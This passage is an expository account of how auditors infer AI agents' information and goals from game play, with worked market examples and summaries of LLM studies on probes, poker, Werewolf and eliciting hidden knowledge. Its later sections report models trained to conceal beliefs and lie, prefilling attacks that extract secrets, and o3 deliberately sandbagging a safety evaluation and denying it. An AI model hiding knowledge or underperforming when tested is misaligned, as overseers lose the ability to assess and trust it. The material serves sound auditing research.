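The agent in Renault's last example mixes its actions in exactly the right proportion, and its rival draws exactly the right conclusion from them. The theory assumes throughout that agents calculate this precisely. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should move a probability. They make a *best response*, the choice with the highest expected payoff given their beliefs. In equilibrium, they are also right about one another's strategies. They all start from the same probabilities for the state, called a *common prior*, and the auditor assumes that these match how often each state occurs. An auditor who combines data from many days or several games also needs the agents' behaviour to be stable.

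### What goes wrong when an assumption fails

In the market where each producer has only a private forecast, suppose the auditor is missing one number in the payoffs and calculates it from the obedience equations. The true values are r = −1, s = 1 and k = 0. The table shows what happens if the producers depart from the theory in one respect.

| How the producers behave | Output after a forecast of 112 | What the auditor infers | Share of uncertainty about demand that one producer's output removes |
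|---|---|---|---|
| As the theory assumes | 54 | The true payoffs | 0.50 |
| They move their estimates a quarter of the way towards the forecast instead of half | 52.4 | s = 0.6, if r is known | 0.50 |
| They make random slips with a standard deviation of 3 units | 54 on average | s = 1.27, if r is known | 0.36 |
| They expect the others to produce 50 units whatever the demand | 56 | r = 0, if s is known | 0.50 |
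| They think demand averages 90 | 52.3 | An extra cost of 3.3 per unit, if r and s are known | 0.50 |

Producers that learn too little from their forecasts seem to care less about demand than they actually do, and producers that misjudge one another seem not to react to one another at all. An auditor who knew all the payoffs would find that only the first of these records fits any information structure, but wouldn't know which assumption had failed in the others.

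A wrong prior can also hide an agent's information completely. Suppose the agent that chooses contracts has a forecast that is right three quarters of the time, but wrongly thinks that only one contract in five is good. Even after a favourable forecast, it puts the probability that the contract is good at 43 percent, so it declines every contract. An auditor who assumed that the agent knew the true odds would conclude that it had no information.

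Unstable behaviour is the biggest problem when the auditor compares games. Changing the fee per contract let the auditor tell apart the all-or-nothing source and the noisy one because nothing else changed. If the developer had updated the agent in the same week and made it more cautious, the auditor could have mistaken that caution for evidence about the agent's source.

### What models infer from the history of a game

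*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tests updating and best response in the most detail. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu used three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, so that they could examine their internal activations. The models played three kinds of game. The first was a repeated two-action game against an opponent that chose between the actions with fixed but hidden probabilities. The second was a three-player version of Kuhn poker with 20 cards. The third was The Chameleon, a party game in which every player but one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they all vote on who doesn't know the word.

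The researchers measured what a model had inferred by training a *linear probe*, which predicts a hidden fact from a weighted sum of the model's activations just before it acts. They also asked the model to state the same fact. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers on four of the five facts tested. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe.

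A probe might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. To check this, the researchers trained a similar predictor on the raw facts in the prompt for the repeated games. It estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did, since these are easy to get by counting past moves, but it did no better than chance on harder questions, such as which of two types the opponent was. The model must therefore have done some of the computation needed to answer the harder questions.

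The models' inferences were fragile. In the larger models, the probes identified the opponent's type more than 75 percent of the time when the two types differed only in how often they chose each action. Accuracy fell below 65 percent when each type also behaved differently in red and blue rounds.

The models updated their beliefs less accurately as games went on. The researchers compared each change in a model's beliefs with the change that Bayes' rule required. In the repeated games, Llama's internal beliefs at first moved by about the right amount, but later moved too little. The correlation between actual and correct changes in the models' internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by round ten of the repeated games and by the third turn of the other two games. An auditor who assumed correct updating would overestimate how much late evidence affects such a model.

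*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models approximate Bayesian updating well by default. They still deviated from it in predictable ways, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. Because these deviations are predictable, an auditor who has measured them can allow for them.

A model can also be confidently wrong. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite play a chess variant in which each side can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece. Every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece held the role. When it captured a piece that it had considered at least 50 percent likely to hold the role, it was right in 1 of 62 cases. The test is hard because the opponent protects the piece that holds the role, so a piece that is easy to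 capture is less likely to be the right one. Flash-Lite is also a small, cheap model, and the four other configurations that Joshi tested made only 8 to 24 such captures each. Still, an observer who took one of Flash-Lite's confident captures as a sign that it knew which piece held the role would nearly always have been wrong.

### From beliefs to actions

Even a model with accurate beliefs may not act on them. For the repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned had it best responded to the beliefs the probe decoded. It would have earned more in about 95 percent of games. Llama's actual play closed 34 percent of the gap between random and perfect play, and acting on the decoded beliefs would have closed 96 percent of the remaining gap.

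Part of the trouble was that Llama was biased toward the label A. It often gave the best action a probability above 90 percent when that action was labeled A, but a much lower one when it was labeled B. The bias toward A remained after the researchers swapped the labels.

The researchers also altered the models' activations along the direction the probe had found, to mimic a different hidden fact. In the repeated games, this shifted the models' choices as expected in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, it did no better than chance. A probe can therefore find information that has little effect on what the model does.

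In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) compared actions with stated beliefs at every decision in five games. Their three models were smaller still, with 12 to 14 billion parameters. Without memory of earlier play, the models put 39 to 53 percent of their probability on actions that were best given their own stated beliefs, compared with 36 to 38 percent expected by chance. The researchers asked for the belief separately, after the model had acted, so the action may have followed from a different, unstated belief.

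*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Capable models' stated probabilities were informative, and even weaker models' actions varied systematically with a single underlying belief across different ways of posing the question. But the actions didn't always follow from the stated probability and the instructions. For each model and each way of posing the question, the study estimated how high the underlying belief had to be before the model was more likely than not to act. An auditor could use this measured threshold instead of the one the payoffs imply.

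Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* how hard it is to tell what an agent does with an input. They ran 1,080 games of Werewolf with one model, deepseek-chat, in every role. In the game, three hidden werewolves try to eliminate six other players, and everyone votes by day on whom to expel. For each agent, a separate program estimated every player's likely role, using hand-set weights and only the events that the agent could see. The six other players won 20.5 percent of 200 games without the agents seeing these estimates, and 39 percent of 200 matched games with the agents seeing them.

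In theory, the estimates should have made no difference, because they contained no facts about the game that the agents lacked, and a Bayesian agent would already have drawn its own conclusions from the same events. The agents didn't simply follow the program either, since their choices matched its top suggestion only about 21 percent of the time. Oddly, showing the estimates only to the werewolves helped their opponents more (31.3 percent wins) than showing them only to the opponents (25.3 percent), though with 150 games in each condition, chance could explain the difference. Gao and colleagues leave the cause unresolved.

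The estimates weren't the agents' own beliefs and were often wrong, so the 21 percent doesn't measure how irrational the agents were. When only the werewolves' opponents saw the estimates, the top suspect was a werewolf 49 percent of the time, compared with roughly 37.5 percent for a random guess. Stronger instructions to follow the estimates raised agreement only from 25 to 28 percent and didn't improve the results. An auditor who found the estimates in an agent's log could conclude that the agent had received them and that they probably affected the game, but not that the agent believed them.

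### Stronger models

Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests that didn't require internal access on GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 reasoned in writing before they answered, which made their stated beliefs much more accurate in almost every test and largely removed the preference for certain letters. Their updating still got worse over a long game, but more slowly. GPT-5.4 mini answered without written reasoning. A best response to its own stated beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5 percent of games with two actions, but in 28.1 percent of games with three.

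Newer models play much better. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) measures how much models lose at poker against a program that plays close to an equilibrium. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds (the larger of the compulsory bets) per 100 hands, more than the 65 it would have lost by folding every hand. GPT-5.3 lost 16. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tests models on 50 games and six new ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had no regret on 99.1 percent of its decisions, and on at least 98.6 percent even in the hardest third. Most other frontier models did worse on the hardest games. Best response is now a good approximation of how the best models play games with clear rules and known payoffs.

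An agent can best-respond perfectly to its opponent and still not play an equilibrium strategy. Against the optimal second player in Kuhn poker, for example, the first player could bet every jack and every king without lowering its expected winnings. A bet would then mean a king half the time, instead of three quarters of the time as in equilibrium. An opponent that adapted could exploit this habit, but a test against a fixed equilibrium opponent wouldn't reveal it.

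Strong models differ in how they play. In *Poker Arena* (2026), the share of hands models entered ranged from 14.8 percent for Gemini to 32 percent for GPT, so entering a hand is probably stronger evidence of good cards when Gemini does it. In *Game Arena* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 won 17.6 big blinds per 100 hands against other models, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost 15.2 and GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. An equilibrium player can't lose on average in two-player poker where the players swap seats, so the models with large losses weren't playing an equilibrium. An auditor inferring an agent's cards from its bets would do better to learn how that model bets with each card than to assume equilibrium play.

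### Does the same agent keep playing the same way?

An auditor's findings about a model may not hold after its prompt changes. In *PokerSkill* (2026), with the same rules, cards and model weights, a different prompting framework cut GPT-5.5's losses at poker from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20.4 to 8.0.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tried to recognise the strategies behind language models' choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers simulated four well-known strategies and trained classifiers to tell them apart: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat (copy the other player's last move), and win-stay, lose-shift (repeat a move that scored well and otherwise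 switch). With random errors in 5 percent of moves, the best classifier was about 94 percent accurate.

They then applied it to ten-round games between LLMs and kept only the cases where its confidence was above 90 percent. GPT-4o's most common strategy was win-stay, lose-shift, at 34 percent, and it always defected in 10 percent of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always cooperated in 32 percent of cases. Mistral Large used all four strategies fairly evenly.

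These labels are less certain than the classifier's accuracy suggests. If both players cooperate in all ten rounds, always cooperating, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift produce the same moves, so Huynh and colleagues used rules to add every label that fitted a record. The classifier also can't recognise any strategy beyond its four, and its 94 percent accuracy was measured on simulated players, not on LLMs.

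The researchers' other results are a more direct problem for an auditor. The models' strategies depended on the language of the prompt, even though the game was the same. When the researchers multiplied every payoff by the same number, which leaves each player's best choice unchanged, GPT-4o defected more at lower stakes and Mistral Large at higher ones. These models are now old, and current ones may not behave the same way. But an auditor who wants to use a record from one game to predict a model's play in another needs to check that wording and scale don't affect how that model plays.

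### Why the lower bound survives

One conclusion needs none of these assumptions. Suppose the agent's action a depends on the state θ only through its signal t, perhaps with some unrelated randomness. *Mutual information*, written I(θ; t), measures in bits how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the state on average. For example, learning for certain whether a contract is good is worth one bit if the odds are even. We can count the information in the signal and the action together in two ways:

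I(θ; t, a) = I(θ; t) + I(θ; a | t) = I(θ; a) + I(θ; t | a).

Here I(θ; a | t) is what the action adds for someone who already knows the signal. By assumption, it adds nothing, so this term is zero. The term I(θ; t | a) can't be negative. It follows that

I(θ; a) ≤ I(θ; t).

An action can't carry more information about the state than the signal does. This result is the *data-processing inequality*. Its proof doesn't use payoffs, beliefs or equilibrium, so the result holds however badly the agent reasons.

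The agent that accepts three quarters of the good contracts and declines three quarters of the bad ones reveals 0.19 bits per contract, so its signal must contain at least that much information. An agent that misreads its forecasts might instead accept a quarter of the good contracts and three quarters of the bad ones. No private information could make these choices optimal, but they still reveal 0.19 bits per contract, so the auditor can conclude that the agent's source is at least as informative as a forecast that is right three quarters of the time.

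The same is true of the lower bound on variance reduction. The action is a noisy version of the signal, so the best prediction of demand from the signal is at least as accurate as the best prediction from the action. That prediction is at least as accurate as the straight-line prediction that the bound measures. The bound therefore doesn't require normal distributions or equilibrium. In the table of mistaken producers, the forecast always removes half of the uncertainty. The producers' mistakes lower the bound in one case but never raise it above one half.

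An LLM computes its activations from its inputs and then its action from those activations, so the bound applies to the activations too. Sobotka and colleagues found a gap between what probes could decode from the activations and how the models played, and the gap is in the direction the inequality allows.

The bound may be too low to be useful. Kingston and colleagues identified 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the equilibrium strategy depended on what the player had seen. In 10 of them, the model always chose the same action when the same options were available. An auditor would get a bound of zero from such choices, even if the model had seen a decisive card. These figures are for models that always choose their most likely action. When the researchers allowed a little randomness, far fewer combinations had constant actions.

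### When an action carries information from elsewhere

The inequality requires the signal to include everything that connects the agent's action to the state. Suppose a developer expects strong demand and changes the agent's instructions to "produce more". The agent's output will then follow demand even if the agent never sees a forecast. The bound still holds if the auditor counts the instructions as part of the signal, but the information came from the developer.

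Changes over time can cause the same confusion even when no one has a forecast. If a routine update in the summer made the agent produce more, and demand happens to be higher in the autumn, the auditor will find a correlation between demand and the agent's output over the year. The correlation would disappear if the auditor looked at the months before and after the update separately.

An agent may also affect the state. If the auditor treats the closing price as the state, a large purchase can correlate with it because the purchase raised the price. Demand in the market example doesn't have this problem, because the producers can't change it.

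### What the auditor loses

An upper limit on what an agent knows, inferred from its choices, is valid only if the agent chooses well. Suppose an agent knows the quality of every contract and accepts all the good ones. It also accepts half of the bad ones, because "accept" is labelled A and the agent favours that label. Its accepted contracts are still profitable on average and its declined ones are all bad, so it passes Caplin and Martin's test. Its choices reveal 0.31 bits, which is a correct lower bound on what it knows. But an auditor who assumed best responses would wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't recognise some of the bad contracts.

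Such an agent's goals are just as hard to infer. An auditor who somehow knew that the agent recognised every bad contract might conclude that it wanted some of them.

Predictions for new games are the least secure. If the developer swapped the labels, the agent might decline all the bad contracts and half of the good ones, although the theory treats the relabeled game as the same game. Even Miyashita's guarantee about how much output will vary under a tax holds only if the producers respond optimally to their forecasts. If the new tax rate in the prompt led the agents to ignore their forecasts and always produce 44 units, the variance of output would be zero, even though their forecasts were as good as before.

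## Which tests can an auditor run to separate the explanations?

If the record of play fits several explanations, an auditor who can run experiments can change the game, the other agents or the agent's inputs, and see which explanations still fit. An auditor who can only watch has to accept the ambiguity.

### Changing the game

When an agent chose contracts alone, changing the fee was enough to separate the all-or-nothing source from the noisy one. With several agents, a new game also changes what each expects the others to do. Bergemann and colleagues handle this by imagining what they call a *linked game*, in which the agents play the old and new games at the same time. Each agent picks an action in both games and receives the sum of the two payoffs.

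Their theorem states that one information structure can explain the records from both games if and only if some Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE) of the linked game reproduces both. Let q(a, â, θ) be a joint distribution of the state, the actions a in the old game and the actions â in the new one. For the old game, obedience requires

Σ q(a, â, θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0 for every agent i, every pair (aᵢ, âᵢ) and every aᵢ′,

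where the sum is over the states and the other agents' actions in both games. The same must hold for the new game with its own payoffs. Each agent must therefore be content with each action even when it knows both of its actions. This is how the assumption of fixed information enters, because anything the agent knew when it chose aᵢ, it also knows when it chooses âᵢ.

The proof uses the fact that payoffs add across the two games, so an equilibrium of the linked game is a pair of equilibria, one for each game, based on the same signals. Bergemann and Morris showed that some information can explain an outcome exactly when that outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE), and this also applies to the linked game. An auditor who thinks the agents' information may have changed completely between the games can weaken the condition, so that each action only has to be best for an agent that knows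 only that action.

In one example, two firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market. Each firm's entry cost is 0 or 2, and all four combinations are equally likely. A firm earns revenue of 3 if it enters alone and 1 if both enter. In the record, each firm enters exactly when its cost is 0.

Each firm must know its own cost, because its action follows that cost perfectly. A firm with no cost gains by entering whether or not its rival does, so its entry doesn't show whether it knows the rival's cost. A firm with a cost of 2 would gain 1 by entering if its rival stayed out and lose 1 if its rival entered. With no information about the rival, it is indifferent between entering and staying out. Any clue about the rival's cost would sometimes make entry profitable, yet high-cost firms never enter, so they must know nothing about their rivals' costs.

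Now suppose the auditor adds an amount z to the payoff from entering. If z is −0.5, the firms pay a fee of 0.5 to enter. A low-cost firm still gains at least 0.5 by entering, and a high-cost firm that knows nothing about its rival expects to lose 0.5. Low-cost firms therefore still enter, high-cost firms still stay out, and the firms' combined profit averages 1.5. If the auditor sees a high-cost firm enter, something besides the fee has changed. For example, if the firms had learned each other's costs, one could safely enter when both costs were high, and the average combined profit could rise to 1.625.

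With a subsidy, the prediction is less precise. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2021), in *Online Appendix to Counterfactuals with Latent Information*, construct equilibria that reach the limits they found by computer. For z from 0 to 1, combined profit lies between 2 + z − 1/(2 − z) and 2 + 2z²/(1 + z). (The printed upper limit has a sign error, corrected here.)

| Amount added to the payoff from entering | Lowest combined profit | Highest combined profit |
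|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The range appears because the firms may share a signal unrelated to costs, such as a public random number. High-cost firms had no need for such a signal in the original record, so the auditor can't tell whether it exists. With a subsidy, they may use it to decide who enters. Combined profit is highest if the signal never leads two high-cost firms to enter together, and lowest if it leads both to enter as often as they will tolerate.

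Profit could fall from 2 to 1.5 even if the game doesn't change. High-cost firms are indifferent between entering and staying out, so they could start entering on the signal and take revenue from low-cost rivals. An auditor who saw this drop might wrongly conclude that the firms had learned something new.

Payoffs are a better guide to players' information in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the appendix's example, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and each player picks a number. Player 1 wins 2 from player 2 if both pick the state, loses 1 if their numbers differ, and otherwise wins nothing. If neither knows the state, player 1 averages 0 in every equilibrium. That average can reach 1/2 if only player 1 learns the state, and −1/2 if only player 2 does. So if both still play well but the long-run average moves away from 0, at least one player's information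 has changed.

All these comparisons fail if the new payoffs lead an agent to do more or less research. An auditor can reduce this risk by drawing the fee at random and announcing it only after the agent has finished reading. The fee must also be unrelated to the state and to the agent's signal, as Bergemann and colleagues assume when they use random payoff changes to recover an agent's beliefs.

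### Taking the other agents out of the problem

The auditor can also give the agent a task in which nobody else's action matters. The AI analysts discussed earlier were scored almost entirely on closeness to the average published estimate. Their forecasts removed 0.91 of the variance in demand, but their estimates revealed a reduction of only 0.54. If an auditor scores one of them only on closeness to the truth, its best answer is E[θ], and the auditor recovers the full 0.91.

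To see why, write e for the agent's estimate E[θ]. The error θ − e is uncorrelated with e, because otherwise the agent could use the correlation to improve its estimate. It follows that Cov(e, θ) = Var(e). The squared correlation between the estimate and the state is then

Cov(e, θ)² / (Var(e) · σ²) = Var(e)/σ²,

which is the variance reduction. This is the case in which Miyashita's lower bound is exact, and it stays exact if the action is any straight-line function of the estimate.

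Such a task can also separate ignorance from unusual goals. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if an agent has an incentive to guess the state accurately and still makes mistakes, it can't have full information. An agent that accepts bad contracts on purpose has no obvious reason to guess their quality wrongly.

The auditor can keep the other agents in the game if the agent knows exactly what they will do. In the market with private and public forecasts, an agent produced 53 units on each of two days, although it estimated demand at 104 on one day and 108 on the other. Suppose the auditor runs a copy of the agent on the same inputs and tells it, truthfully, that programs now play the other producers and always make 50 units. The copy produces 54 units on the first day and 58 on the second, so the auditor can infer both estimates.

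The auditor can then use the two runs on the same inputs to separate the agent's view of the world, E[θ], from its view of its rivals, E[A]. The agent's output in the real market was E[θ] − E[A], so E[A] was 104 − 53 = 51 on the first day and 108 − 53 = 55 on the second.

Programmed partners can also reveal the agent's goals. One complete record fitted interaction strengths r from 0.5 to −1 and beyond, because it gave only one equation, 1 = 0.5r + 0.6s, for two unknowns. If the auditor raises the programmed partner's output by one unit while keeping the agent's inputs fixed, and the agent cuts its own output by half a unit, then r is −0.5 and the equation gives s as about 2.08.

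Both kinds of task work only if the agent believes the description. An agent that suspects its partners are real producers will keep reacting to them. If the agent makes random errors, the squared correlation is again only a lower bound. An auditor who tests agents one at a time will still miss a secret split among them.

### Giving copies of the agent different inputs

A developer, or an outside auditor with enough access, can run copies of an AI agent that differ only in whether they receive one document, such as a sales report. An economist studying a firm can't rerun events with a manager who never saw the report. Because the auditor decides which copies get the document, any difference in average play comes from the document and not from a change in the agent's instructions that happened to coincide with strong demand.

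Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a producer's agent uses its demand forecast and whether it considers what its rivals know. The auditor prepares three versions of the prompt. The first contains no forecast. The second contains a forecast of 112 and states that every producer has its own forecast. The third contains the same forecast and states that every producer has received it. The table shows the expected output for each version if the agent and its rivals all behave in the same way.

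| How the agent behaves | No forecast | Private forecast of 112 | Shared forecast of 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the theory assumes | 50 | 54 | 53 |
| It ignores the forecast | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It expects the others to produce 50 whatever the demand | 50 | 56 | 56 |
| It moves its estimate a quarter of the way to the forecast instead of half | 50 | 52.4 | 51.5 |

The last two versions differ only in the sentence about who has the forecast. Changing that sentence doesn't alter the agent's estimate of demand, so a difference in output comes from the agent's expectations about its rivals.

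The number of runs depends on how much output varies when the prompt is the same. Suppose each run has a standard deviation σ of 3 units. With n runs of each version, the difference between two averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5 percent significance level, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/d² = 15.7σ²/d².

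The auditor needs only about 9 runs of each version to detect the four-unit difference between having a private forecast and having none. Detecting the one-unit difference between the private and shared forecasts takes 142 runs of each. Running all three versions 142 times makes 426 runs, which is little work for a developer but more experiments than anyone could run on a real firm.

Adding a document can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to its content, perhaps because a longer prompt makes the agent more cautious. The auditor should therefore also compare a forecast of 112 with one of 88 in otherwise identical text. If the forecasts are private, agents that respond as the theory assumes would produce 54 and 46 respectively.

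Input swaps can help expose a secret split between two agents. If the auditor changes one agent's coin flip from heads to tails and that agent switches from A to B, it is using the flip. The auditor still has to examine the other agent's input to learn what the two flips mean together.

An agent may use information in a document even if removing that document doesn't change its play. If two documents contain the same forecast, for example, the auditor has to remove both to see an effect. The auditor also can't remove what the model learned in training by editing its prompt.

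A copy known to have the information can serve as a benchmark. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to act on a hidden fact but deny knowing it. One model, for example, gave answers suited to a woman but claimed to know nothing about the user's gender. On tasks that required the hidden fact, the trained models did far better than untrained copies and about as well as untrained copies that had the fact in the prompt. An auditor who suspects that an agent has absorbed a confidential report could check whether it plays more like a copy with the report or a copy without it.

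### Paying for an honest answer

Instead of inferring beliefs from play, an auditor could ask for them and reward accuracy. Suppose an agent thinks a contract is good with probability p and reports the probability as q. The auditor fines it (1 − q)² if the contract turns out to be good and q² if it turns out to be bad. The expected fine is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The agent can't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if the agent reports its true belief, so an agent that wants to minimise the fine will report truthfully.

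Miyashita distinguishes his problem from that of designing payments to elicit an agent's belief, which Leonard Savage (1971) and Edi Karni (2009), among others, studied. Such a payment reveals the agent's belief after one particular signal, while an information structure covers all the signals that might have arrived. To learn the structure, an auditor would have to ask several agents for their beliefs on many occasions and track how their answers relate to the state and to one another.

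In a game, the auditor should also ask what the agent expects the others to do. On the day the agent produced 53 units with an estimate of 104, it should have expected average output of 51. If it reports an estimate of 104 and an expected average of 60, its answers don't explain its action. But this check can't catch every lie. An agent that reported 108 and 55 would also pass, because those numbers also imply an output of 53.

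The fine deters lying only if the agent has no stronger reason to lie. An agent that is 90 percent sure but reports 50 percent raises its expected fine by 0.4² = 0.16. If keeping its secret is worth 10 to the agent, the auditor has to multiply the fines by more than 62.5 to make honesty the better choice.

It may be unclear what a fine means for an LLM agent, because a line in the prompt about losing points affects the answer only if the model tries to keep its points. The developer could instead train the model on its score, but the trained model might no longer behave like the agent under investigation. Even a model that tries to answer honestly may report a belief that differs from the one guiding its play, as the experiments with probes found.

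### Drawing out what a model doesn't state

Other researchers try to obtain the information without the model's cooperation. Cywiński and colleagues tested several methods on three kinds of trained models: the one with information about the user's gender, one with a secret word, and one that followed an encoded instruction in its prompt. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret.

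The most effective method was *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. The auditor then succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for both gender and the encoded instruction. Chance gives 50 percent for gender, and the auditor had five guesses at the instruction. The secret word was much harder to extract because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

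Methods that read the model's internal activations also helped the auditor, but when the auditor asked about the secret directly, they helped less than prefilling did. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without recalling the secret. This suggests that an auditor should read an agent's activations while it is using the information, for instance when it places an order, and not only while it denies having any.

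These models learned their secrets in a single round of training and might have revealed some of them in ordinary conversation. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that already withheld information. Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but the models sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently learned some of the facts. The researchers wrote 90 questions whose answers cover more than 1,500 facts and asked each question ten times.

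The smaller of the two main models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave 26 percent of the censored facts without any special method and 73 percent after training on honest answers about unrelated topics. That training included none of these facts, so the model must already have contained them. An auditor who relied on the original answers would have badly underestimated how many of them it could give.

Some methods seemed to work mainly by disrupting the model's habit of concealment. Adding earlier questions and answers to the conversation made the model more truthful, even when those exchanges were ordinary chat. No method removed all the false answers. One version of prefilling has the model continue the *user's* side of the conversation. It had worked well on the models with trained secrets but made the censored models less honest. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that works on one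 model will work on another, or treat a method's failure as proof that there is nothing to find.

When the researchers presented a censored model's answer as if another system had written it, the model judged whether the answer was truthful nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Asking directly for a confession was less reliable. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

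Lie detection is much harder when a model has learned to deny something about itself. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors. One was a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning, two used the tested model's internal activations, and one used the probabilities of its answers to follow-up questions. When prompts told models to lie, the last three detectors had a typical balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. This measure averages the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. On 13 models that had learned to lie through training, the same three detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65.

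The detector that read the reasoning still scored 0.82, but the test was biased in its favour because the researchers kept only cases in which the written reasoning showed that the model held the hidden belief. This was hard to avoid, because proving that a model is lying requires first establishing what it believes, which is itself a kind of lie detection. A model that kept its beliefs out of its written reasoning too would have been excluded.

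Cooney and colleagues also used tasks that require the hidden knowledge without asking for it. To translate "I was very pleased" into French, a model has to choose between a masculine and a feminine adjective. Models trained to hold a belief about the user's gender revealed it in 60 percent of such cases on one base model and 78 percent on another. By contrast, the earlier model from Cywiński's team meant to believe the user was female still assumed a man 23 percent of the time.

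Such tasks resemble the theorists' approach, because the auditor designs a decision in which the information is useful and watches what the agent does. Good performance gives a lower bound on what the agent knows, even if it denies knowing anything. Poor performance is weaker evidence, since the agent can often complete the task acceptably without using the information.

### When the agent behaves differently in a test

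Any of these experiments can fail if the agent treats a test differently from its ordinary work. It may have fewer documents in the test, put less effort into reading them, or know just as much but have a reason to hide it. An agent that expects an auditor to act on the results is much like Kyle's insider when it has to disclose its orders. The agent's action affects what others believe, so the task is no longer the simple guessing problem the auditor intended.

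Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. Cooney and colleagues trained models to underperform on maths questions in English but not in other languages. An auditor who tested such a model only in English would underestimate its ability. Each version of a test gives a lower bound on the model's ability, so the auditor should use several versions and rely on the highest score, after checking that it isn't due to chance.

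The auditor can make a test harder to recognise by running it during the agent's real work. In the market where each producer has only a private forecast, suppose the developer withholds the forecast from one agent on randomly chosen days. The agent's average output is 50 with or without the forecast, so the auditor has to compare how output responds to demand. On days with the forecast, output should rise by a third of a unit for each extra unit of demand, and on the other days it shouldn't respond to demand. If the agent also makes random slips of 3 units, the auditor needs a little over 20 days of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The agent may still notice that its forecast is missing, and the developer loses some profit on those days.

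An auditor can also check the test against ordinary play. Suppose an agent's output in the market removes 0.64 of the uncertainty about demand, but its guesses in a test remove only 0.3. If sampling error doesn't explain the gap, the agent may have had worse inputs in the test, handled the task badly or held something back. The auditor can rule out worse inputs by reusing the exact inputs from the market days in the test.

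If both figures are low, the agent may know little, or it may be hiding what it knows in both places. Hiding it in the market is expensive, though, because a producer that ignored its private and public forecasts to look uninformed would lose the 10.9 a day those forecasts add to its profit.
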